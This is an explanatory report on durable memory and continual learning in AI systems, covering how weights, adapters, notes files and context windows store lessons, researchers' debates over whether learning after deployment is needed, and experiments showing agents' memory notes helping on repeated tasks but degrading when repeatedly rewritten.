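# Durable memory and continual learning in AI systems, and whether they will be concentrated in cloud services

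## What would durable memory and continual learning add to today's AI systems?

Durable memory in an AI system is information from past use that still affects the system's behaviour in later sessions. Continual learning is broader and means lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of earlier abilities. A new employee shows both within a week, but the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show little of either on their own, because their developers finish training a model and then serve it unchanged until the next version replaces it. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes this as the hurdle AI tools still face as they compete with people on more and more tasks.

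Chatbots can seem to remember their users because software looks up stored text and supplies it to the model again. For example, a chatbot may greet someone by name a month after their last conversation, even though the model itself has not changed.

Researchers disagree about how far AI can advance without learning while in use. They also disagree about whether such learning, if it is developed, would take place only in the very large data centres run by a few companies or also on hardware that users and firms control. The answers depend largely on the kind of learning.

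### How a model gets its abilities, and when it stops changing

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are numbers, such as the -0.180 and 0.191 that open Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Even a specialist can tell very little from looking at a model's weights.

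The weights start out random, and training sets them through an enormous number of small corrections. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An error measure, L, is large when the token that really came next had a low probability. For each weight w, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

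$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The network learns almost nothing from one step, but over very many steps it acquires facts and skills. Each fact or skill is spread over many weights, and each weight contributes to many of them, so later training can damage abilities unrelated to the new lesson. Researchers call the abrupt form of this damage catastrophic forgetting.

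Developers do most of this work in one long run, called pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as X-ray images or well-written answers to customers.

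Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so engineers often train an adapter instead, a small set of new weights that works alongside the frozen ones. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take one table of weights in the model, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables, B (4,096 rows by 8 columns) and A (8 rows by 4,096 columns):

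$$W' = W + BA$$

Training changes only A and B, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original table. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from Transformer, a news site that covers AI, compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for small changes but couldn't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Adapters are attractive because they are small. By the article's estimate, one needs about as much memory as a short phone video.

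*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing a model means that its weights stop changing. The evaluation depends on this, because testers can then examine the same model that users will get. To update a model, developers collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, test it and release it. A user's complaint can therefore affect the weights, but only months later, mixed with everyone else's, and only if the developer chooses to train on it.

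A frozen model can still use new information if that information is in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far and any files the user has supplied. Some windows now run to one or two million tokens; Transformer puts two million at roughly 25 novels. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model can pick up a new task from a few examples placed in the window. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

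### One correction, kept in three places

The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that keeps making the same mistake in a team's code after a hundred corrections. To see where a correction can be stored, suppose a team has banned a certain date-handling library from its shared code repository in favor of the programming language's built-in date functions. The assistant, whose training data contains many uses of that library, uses it anyway. A developer replies that the library is not allowed in this repository.

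If the correction stays only in the context, it works immediately. The model processes the developer's sentence before each later answer, so the next function it writes uses the built-in dates. When the developer closes the session, that text is gone. The next morning the assistant proposes the same library again, because its weights have not changed.

The assistant could also save a note. It writes "no date library in this repository, use the built-in functions" to a file, and the program that runs the assistant loads the file at the start of every session. Coding tools already use such files, two common names being CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md. The ban now lasts beyond the session, any team member can read, correct or delete it, and a different model could use it as well. But the ban is stored only as text. It takes up room in the context window each time, it has no effect unless the program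 supplies it at the right moment, and the model still has to follow it. It can also turn up in the wrong place. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies coding agents that save written repair rules while the model stays frozen, and points out that a rule learned from one kind of bug may enter the prompt for another kind through a shared memory. The library ban could similarly be applied to a second repository where the library is allowed.

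Training the correction into the weights takes more work. A person or program has to turn the one-sentence correction into training examples, which are date problems from this repository, each paired with a solution that avoids the library. Training then changes the weights so that the model is likely to produce such solutions, and the assistant no longer needs a reminder taking up space in its context. But the model may learn to avoid the library only in this repository or everywhere, and if other customers use the same weights, the change affects them too. Putting the change in an adapter prevents this, because the provider can load the adapter for this team alone and leave the shared model untouched.

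Notes and weights differ most in how easily something can be removed from them. Anyone can delete a line from a file of notes, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a habit from the weights to brain surgery that nobody knows how to do reliably. Hindustan Times reports a claim from a November 2026 blog post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fixed a known bug in a small language model by editing its weights. The models in these experiments are thousands of times smaller than Astra. If the habit is in an adapter, the team can delete the whole adapter, but this also removes everything else the adapter had learned.

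A note is plainly the better choice for a single rule, but the case for updating the weights gets stronger as corrections accumulate. After a year, a good programmer has learned thousands of small lessons about a codebase, many of which depend on each other, and could not write most of them down. Experiments are needed to determine whether an assistant could do as well with notes alone. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) is among the works that test context and weight updates under the same protocol.

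### What counts as continual learning

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of online posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, calls an agent a continual learner if it undergoes lasting updates during deployment. An agent here is a language model together with software that lets it take actions, such as editing files. This is close to a yes-or-no test, and an assistant with a notes file passes it. How well an agent learns is a matter of degree. The series judges this by whether the updates keep coming and persist, whether the agent efficiently gains useful knowledge and abilities from them, and whether its existing abilities stay intact.

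Each of these can fail separately. An assistant that records every remark in a thousand-line file has persistent memory, but that memory isn't very useful. One that needs five hundred examples to learn the library ban learns inefficiently, since a human colleague needs to hear it only once. And if learning the ban makes an assistant write worse database code, it has lost some of an old skill.

The same authors list five parts of an agent that can take lasting updates, and the library ban could live in any of them:

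- the weights, through training of the kind just described;
- the context window, if it is long enough and the session never resets;
- a memory bank, which may hold written notes or stored activations (the intermediate numbers that a model computes from a text, saved for reuse);
- the scaffold, meaning the program around the model, which could gain a step that scans each proposed change for the library and sends offending code back;
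- the tools, if the assistant writes itself a small checking command and keeps it.

Other papers use "harness" for nearly everything on this list except the weights. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) counts the standing instructions, accumulated memory, skill files and control code as parts of the harness, and notes that changes to any of them require few resources and take effect immediately.

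Not everyone accepts the broad definition. The Oxford essay reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and explicitly excludes retrieved documents and remembered chats. Transformer agrees, arguing that a chatbot that consults a database about its user isn't learning. Earlier research partly supports this narrower definition. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), classical research assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights carry the result, and that gradient steps like the one above produce it. The first assumption is also a problem for the narrower definition, because much of the older work trained a network on one task after another in the laboratory and did not involve learning from users.

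Recent work has mostly moved to the broad sense. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, include in-context learning and the memory features already in wide use, next to weight changes that are still under research. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the problem as one of growing competence while the world changes, whichever component the update goes to. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, puts both senses in one formula:

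$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

We write θ for the model's weights, s for the state the agent keeps outside them, e for the experience available at stage n, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. Saving a note changes s but not θ, while training changes θ. A correction that is lost when the session ends changes neither. In the classical continual learning setting, the aim is always to improve θ, even when the method stores some old examples in s to help.

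"AI systems do not learn after release" is roughly true in the narrow sense of learning and false in the broad one, and people who argue about it are often using different senses. Both senses are useful. Someone who tests a model for safety cares whether the tested weights are still in use, while a customer cares only whether the assistant stops making the mistake. Most of the disagreement can be avoided by using "external memory" for notes, records or stored activations outside the weights, and "in-weights learning" for changes to the weights or to a trained add-on such as an adapter. Continual learning then covers both, provided that the system improves. Memory alone does not guarantee improvement, since an assistant can recall every past conversation and still write the same bad code.

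The Continual Learning Exam gives some idea of how much room for improvement there is. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each made up of five levels of work in the same job, with later levels building on earlier ones. The agents kept their notes and skills from task to task, but their weights stayed frozen. Even with feedback on a failed submission and a second try, the best combination, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores measure more than learning, because an agent may fail a level either by making poor use of earlier experience or because the work was too hard for it. An agent that fails a level also can't attempt the later ones in that task.

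### What "concentrated in the cloud" can mean

The cloud is computing that customers use over the internet, in data centres that belong to someone else. A hosted model runs there, on its provider's servers, and users send it requests without receiving the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Its developer gives up a good deal of control at release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that developers can no longer revise earlier training decisions once the weights are public, and that versions become hard to trace as they spread.

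What a system learns may stay with one user or organisation, or be shared among many users. A personal copy is a version of a model whose weights have changed for one user or organisation. A shared model with a private adapter is effectively the same. Pooled learning merges lessons from many users into one model that they all use.

The prediction that learning will end up in the cloud makes three claims, about where the model runs, who holds and controls what it has learned, and whether lessons from many users are pooled. In practice, one of these claims can be true without the others.

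| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who holds what it has learned | Pooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, memory in the user's account | Provider's servers | Provider | No |
| Hosted model, notes file in the team's repository | Provider's servers | The team | No |
| Hosted model, adapter for one customer | Provider's servers | Mostly the provider | No |
| Open-weight model that a firm retrains on rented servers | Cloud company's servers | The firm | No |
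| Open-weight model that a firm retrains on its own machines | The firm's machines | The firm | No |
| Hosted model that its provider retrains on many users' sessions | Provider's servers | Provider | Yes |

The notes file is the clearest case of a split between computing and control. The provider does all the computing and receives the text of the notes with each request, but the team can take the file to a competitor at any time. An adapter for a hosted model is harder to move because it corrects one particular set of weights and is useless without them. Google, for example, lets business customers tune its Gemini models with LoRA, but a customer who left with the adapter file would not have the Gemini weights needed to use it.

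The value of pooling lessons across users depends as much on the lesson as on the technology. Nobody outside the team benefits from knowing about its library ban, and a shared model that learned it would be slightly worse for everyone else. But if a popular library renames a function, the first user to run into the change discovers something that every programmer with the same assistant could use. The larger the share of useful lessons that apply to many users, the more a provider gains from having millions of users to learn from.

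## Do AI systems need to learn after deployment to progress much further?

Language models have improved quickly even though each one stops changing at release, because developers keep replacing them with better ones. Some researchers expect this to continue until models can do most of the work that people do. Others think that staying in a job gives people something that no amount of prior training can supply.

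### Learning on the job

The best-known argument that AI must learn after deployment comes from Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for his podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and draft essays. He rated the results five out of ten, but his main complaint was that they didn't get better. His human editors had improved by noticing what worked with the audience. A model picked up his taste during a session but lost it when the session ended. Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

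He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from them. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* later gives a stricter version, in which an endless line of beginners write the notes themselves and each reads everything the earlier ones wrote. Patel says no sequence of notes would let any of them play well on the first try, because the experience eventually has to accumulate in a brain. He expects the same to be true of many skills that AI will need at work.

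The example depends on the assumption that most of what a worker learns can't be put into words. This is true of playing the saxophone, which depends on control of breath and fingers, but it isn't clear how much office work is like that. One of Patel's own cases is ambiguous. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him after compressing the session into a summary that left out the reason for the change, but a better summary would have included that reason.

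The example also assumes that every new session starts with a beginner, but a language model has already been trained on more text about most professions than any person could read. It is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and finds the previous player's markings on the sheet music. The markings would help her a lot, though she might still need months to play well with the others.

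Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that frequent confusion and difficulty working independently for long, rather than an inability to learn on the job, held models back on most useful tasks. He also thought that simple fine-tuning, with a bit of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a score for good results), would probably fix Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. This partly supports Patel, since fine-tuning changes the weights, but it suggests that the remaining work is closer to engineering than to scientific discovery.

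Patel doubted it because his editors never needed a practice environment built for each part of their work. Greenblatt answered that people also learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting. He thought models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he saw both differences as a matter of degree.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that Patel was right to stress continual learning. Sutskever said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a very able student who would become a programmer or a doctor partly by trial and error on the job. This is an attractive goal, but it doesn't show that training a model in every profession beforehand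 would fail.

Patel discussed that alternative in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The laboratories were working hard to build particular skills into their models before release, which he argued would be pointless if AI that learns like a human were close. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because millions of customers need a model that can handle spreadsheets, and training that skill once might be worthwhile even if every copy could learn it alone.

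### A world that changes after training

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no fixed collection of training data, however large, can cover everything a model will encounter, because in the real world unusual cases never run out and the usual ones keep changing. When conditions differ from its training data, a deployed model can't correct itself, so engineers have to build a new version. They describe this as current AI outsourcing learning to human experts.

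They propose a design with three parts. System A learns from observation, much as a language model learns by predicting text. System B learns from action, like a child who learns to walk by falling over. System M decides when to use each and which data to learn from, as engineers do now. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, developers would optimise System M over millions of simulated lives, then keep it fixed during an agent's life. This would require simulators that run faster than real time and have realistic physics and social behaviour.

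The world changes, but how much this matters depends on the kind of change. If a tax rule changes, a frozen model can look up the new one. If a programming language gains a feature, the model's developer can include it in the next model a few months later. A robot on an unfamiliar kind of floor can't look up how to walk on it or wait for the next release. The argument for learning after deployment is therefore stronger for robots than for office assistants. Dupoux and colleagues present their design as a high-level roadmap, so its value is still to be tested.

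Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a similar view that he calls the big world hypothesis. He thinks the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a stake in being right.

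### New fields of knowledge

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes considers a task harder than any office job, which is to develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He imagines a large group of geniuses sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. Humans would succeed, but Byrnes thinks that language models with frozen weights would not, however long their context windows were.

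Byrnes's main thought experiment uses linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose a developer trains a model on text that contains no trace of the subject, then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

A model produces each token with a forward pass, which runs the text through a fixed number of layers, one after another. In linear algebra, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If understanding an idea takes more steps in a row than the model has layers, one forward pass is not enough. Byrnes argues that writing out intermediate thoughts doesn't help, because the weights are the same on the next pass and the model can't understand its own notes any better than it understood a textbook. A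 human student would get there after some weeks or months because studying changes her brain, but the notes she had by then wouldn't have helped her much on the first day.

A commenter on the post objected that written tokens do remove the limit on depth, because the last layer's output becomes text that the first layer can use on the next pass. The commenter argued that a model that had learned what a matrix is could write an explanation suited to itself, and the stored activations from that explanation could have much of the effect of changed weights. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but thought that more training might improve it.

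Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, so this part of the dispute rests on intuition. The limit on a single forward pass is real, but Byrnes's argument is weaker when applied to many thousands of passes, because developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length partly to get around that limit.

Even if Byrnes is right, his post doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence, as he says explicitly. It leaves aside systems that retrain their own weights on what they discover. In the comments, he says he doesn't believe a closed system of language models could get useful new concepts into its own weights, but he expects someone to invent an algorithm for real continual learning sooner or later. Also, few jobs require a new branch of mathematics. An assistant can learn a company's invoicing rules from a page of notes because it already knows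 what an invoice is. The same commenter argued that AI research, too, may have plenty of progress left that needs no new concepts on the scale of linear algebra.

### Progress with frozen weights

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Transformer also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who makes the weaker claim that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually and stayed at roughly their current level.

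The strongest evidence on this side comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, though METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that point. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the growth.

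So models went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of about two working days without updating their weights during use. This fits Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses mattered more in 2025. It also suggests that written summaries can preserve much of an agent's progress on a long task. METR allowed up to 8 million tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.5's context window held 200,000, so an agent that used the full allowance had to summarize its progress many times.

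However, the time horizon doesn't measure learning on the job. Each test starts afresh, so an employer can't tell from the result whether a model will do its fiftieth task in the same firm better than its first. Byrnes argues that METR's eight-hour programming tasks require no learning from a model. He compares the model to someone who has read code day and night for a century and would only need to combine things they already knew.

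The growth also came from new models, which each learned a great deal in training. Developers have therefore made up for the lack of learning in use by retraining often, at least on tasks of this length. Patel's standard for a video editor is six months on the job, or about 1,000 working hours, roughly 60 times as long as a 16-hour task. At that length, the difference between finishing a task and learning a job starts to disappear, because nobody can finish a six-month project without remembering what they learned in the first month.

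Evidence from companies is less encouraging than the time horizons. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, in which 80% said AI had improved their own productivity but only 37% said it had made any positive contribution to their organisation's earnings. The earnings figure was about the same as a year earlier, although models had become much more capable. This would be expected if Patel is right, because a more capable model still lacks experience of the job, like a new employee. But firms may also be slow to reorganise, or may spend the savings on the AI itself, and the survey doesn't separate these explanations.

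Several people who say that AI systems are held back by missing knowledge of the workplace also sell products meant to supply it. Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, says that the bottleneck is now understanding new and evolving contexts rather than raw intelligence. She wants to train that understanding into the model's weights. Devotion instead leaves the large model unchanged and adds a second model, which learns how the organisation works and improves the prompts that the large model receives. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, told Tech.eu that the lack of learning comes mainly from how companies design and deploy AI, and not necessarily from a limit of the architecture.

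### Could better notes be enough?

In August 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said there was "some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reported. According to Byrnes, Amodei later suggested that longer context windows might be part of the answer.

Raw records of experience take up many tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens can hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that eight months would take 10 billion. If text and audio are enough to capture the work, about 40 million tokens might hold several months. That is still 20 times the size of the largest context windows in common use, so for now a model has to select what to keep.

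The more ordinary proposal is to make models good at choosing what to remember. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that will always be in its context window, such as "this client wants invoices in German", and longer documentation that stays on disk until a later session needs it. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens of memories a day in total, filling that half takes 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the memories and shorten them.

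Developers could also train this skill directly. They would score a model both on its task and on how well a fresh copy, given the model's notes, did on further tasks. Some of these would be similar to the original task and some unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore a note. A small penalty for length would keep the notes short. This is difficult because the model has to work out which parts of what it knows a fresh copy wouldn't already know.

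The proposal makes most sense for facts, preferences and procedures. People have to move these into long-term memory because they can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, whereas a model can hold several books' worth. But notes don't make the underlying model more capable. That still has to wait for the next release, so even on this view the developer has to keep training weights. Patel replies that a model limited to writing files from session to session will never do a whole job as well as a person. Who is right depends on how much of a job can be written down, which probably varies a lot between jobs such as bookkeeping and video editing.

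### How the forecasts have fared

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, that doesn't seem to have happened. On 2 December, Tech.eu still described companies' reasoning models as needing repeated guidance, like new employees. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, a Turkish article from November, calls catastrophic forgetting one of the most important obstacles to AI that learns continually. A laboratory might still have a method it hasn't announced, which press reports wouldn't show. Someone who is happy with coding agents that keep good notes could also say the problem has already been solved in a "satisfying" way.

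Some optimists believe the necessary methods may already exist and just need to work at a larger scale. They often point to two Google designs, Titans and Nested Learning, in which part of the network keeps changing while the model is in use. Early in 2026, the publication Transformer found a good deal of caution about this. The test model for Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the paper's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the work he had presented was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

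Work reported in November 2026 is consistent with this belief but doesn't confirm it. Researchers at Georgia Tech built Synapse, which trains a model on artificial news articles and questions about events it hasn't encountered. According to Inc. Russia, Synapse raised the accuracy of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 on questions about invented events to 79%, compared with 54% for another method. But it sometimes made models worse at recalling exact numbers, and nobody has yet run it continuously on real news.

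The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open-weight model edited its own weights and gained up to 6.6 percentage points on maths problems. Each session started from the original weights, so gains from one session did not carry over to the next. The experiment does not show a model getting steadily better over months of work, which is what the forecasts are about.

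Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel in June 2025 that he gave even odds that, by the end of 2028, AI would learn on the job as humans do. His date depends heavily on his expectation that AI will take over much of AI research before then and speed up such discoveries. In *AI 2027*, a crude version of this learning arrives in early 2027, when a developer fine-tunes its model on new workplace data every week and later every day.

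A similar service is already on sale. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, repeatedly retrains open-weight models on feedback from customers' own applications. Its customers include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses the platform to train models to analyse contracts. People still oversee the training, and Kokotajlo's scenario instead has a leading developer updating its best model. But businesses are paying for frequent retraining even though nobody has solved the underlying problem.

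It is too early to judge the longer forecasts. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. According to Simon Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that useful agents would take about a decade. He was also thinking of something like an employee or an intern. Patel also expected "a broken early version of continual learning" well before the real thing, and that part of his forecast looks accurate so far.

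## How much can a system learn by keeping notes outside its weights?

The lasting memory in today's AI products is mostly written notes. Agents can learn facts and procedures this way and use them when a similar situation comes up again. But they often make their notes worse by rewriting them. There is also less evidence that notes make agents more skilled.

### From one session to the next

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes how an AI agent can save lessons in a memory system called Spark. For example, an agent at a bank might recommend the wrong credit card and get the right answer from a supervisor. After the conversation ends, the model gets one more turn to write a rule of the form "WHEN the customer wants this, THEN do that", along with a title and a question that a future agent might ask when it needs the rule. The model must copy card names and amounts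 exactly and leave out the customer's personal details. A program then checks the rule and rejects it if an important value is missing.

Spark then stores the rule on a server, where other programs filter out malicious or low-value entries and merge duplicates. A simpler system would add a line to a text file.

When another customer asks about credit cards, the agent has to find the rule. In similarity search, a small neural network converts each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the new question as well, and the program compares the two lists:

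$$\text{similarity}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Here q is the question's list and m is the note's. The score is close to 1 if the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The program returns the k notes with the highest scores, which engineers call top-k retrieval. An older method, BM25, scores notes by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

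The program can run such a search on every message or let the model decide when to search. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, lets the model decide. Under its instructions, which appear in *MacAgentBench* (2026), the model should search a file called MEMORY.md and a folder of other notes before it answers anything about earlier work, decisions, dates, people or preferences. It should then fetch only the lines it needs. These lines enter the context window as ordinary text, alongside the conversation.

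### Instruction files, skills and summaries

Coding tools load project instruction files into every session, so agents don't need to search for them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60,000 open-source repositories have one. The files in the paper's test set averaged 641 words and usually described the repository, its tools and its coding style. People write many of these files by hand, but several coding agents also have a command that tells the agent to write one.

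Skill files hold procedures, such as how to prepare a particular report. The model usually starts with only a list of the available skills and opens one when a task requires it. OpenClaw's list in *MacAgentBench* has 53 skills.

Automatic summaries are instead used to keep a long session going. When the context window is nearly full, the program has the model summarise the work so far and then continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on the agent's behaviour. A lost constraint can do more damage than a lost fact, because an agent may detect that a customer's address is missing, but nothing prompts it to look for a prohibition that was dropped from the summary.

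ChatGPT and Claude also save short memories about their users. Early versions saved many irrelevant details, and models tended to bring up memories where they didn't belong. Newer models are better at choosing what to save and when to ignore it.

### Learning from corrections

In July 2026, Tablan and colleagues tested Spark in a simulated bank from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. Another model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. The agent has to look up the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times.

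The researchers compared three versions of the agent, all with frozen weights. The baseline could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between conversations. The second version also kept notes, and after each conversation it was told only whether it had succeeded. The third kept notes and also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed.

With the open-weight model Mistral Large, the baseline succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts. Notes based on success or failure alone raised this to 10.3%, and notes based on corrections raised it to 17.0%. The baseline failed all four attempts at 84 tasks. The agent that learned from corrections solved 22 of these at least once, compared with five for the agent that learned only whether it had succeeded. Some of the 22 may be luck, since the agent solved three of them on its first attempt, before it had received any correction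 on them.

Corrections also helped Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, so the benefit of notes isn't limited to weak models. Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%, and the number of tasks it solved at least once rose from 40 to 62.

But the agents learned something quite narrow. They went through all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so late in the first round the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, but these made no clear difference. Mistral Large solved nine tasks in the first round with corrections and six without notes, a gap small enough to be chance. The improvement came when the agents repeated a task, with a simulated customer who behaved a little differently each time. Learning of this kind would be useful to a bank that gets the same requests every week, but it doesn't show that the agents got better at banking in general.

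The agent also often failed when the right answer was already stored. In the fourth round, when it had received a correction after every earlier failure, Mistral Large still solved only 23 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet 5 solved 48.

The authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark. They ran each version only once, and the feedback in their tests was always correct, whereas a real supervisor would sometimes be wrong. They have released their data and code, so other researchers can check the result.

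### New lessons and old ones

Any system that learns has to balance plasticity, the ability to learn new things, against stability, the ability to keep what it has already learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent with external memory still faces this trade-off, but in a different place. Adding a note leaves the old ones unchanged, and an agent that saves everything learns quickly. But it also fills its store with duplicates and contradictions, which interfere with each other when the program searches the store and assembles the prompt.

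Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in *AGENTCL*, using sequences of tasks in coding, online research and reasoning about language. In their controlled sequences, later tasks can reuse part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from earlier ones. They also use ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee this overlap.

Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new things on the controlled sequences, but hardly at all on the ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse. An agent that benefits from its notes when tasks overlap may therefore gain nothing when they don't. Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs need to combine plasticity with stable reuse better. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a simple notepad, which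 kept old lessons well but adapted less well to new information.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* isolates one cause of the harm. In its experiment, coding agents did 12 rounds of repair work on several families of bugs. The saved skills stayed the same, and only the tasks that could retrieve them changed. That change alone determined whether a skill that helped with one family raised or lowered the agent's overall performance.

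### How rewriting spoils notes

Besides adding notes, many memory systems have the model merge its experiences into general lessons and revise those lessons after each new task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this often works at first and then goes wrong.

One experiment tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI problems, which are puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, that it had already solved without memory. The model went through the puzzles repeatedly and revised its notes after each one, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it could solve only slightly more than half of them. When it instead wrote its notes about all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved all of them.

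The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. In a larger repetition, they used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. Its average success rate still fell sharply, from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

More capable models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent read, revise and delete its own notes however it liked over 400 steps, using four different models:

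| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 was still better off with its notes at the end.

The notes lost details and the conditions under which they applied. For example, "no date library in this repository" could become "avoid date libraries", which sounds reasonable but is wrong. The models also merged lessons from different kinds of task. Each revision then started from the mistakes in the previous one.

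Zhang and colleagues also tried restricting the updates. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it could rewrite its notes in place and 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them. It did best, at 76.6%, when it kept the raw records of its attempts and wrote no lessons. These results may help explain why the bank agent did well, since it was told not to weaken a rule based on a verified answer. The bank agent also ran for only four rounds, which may have been too few for serious damage to build up.

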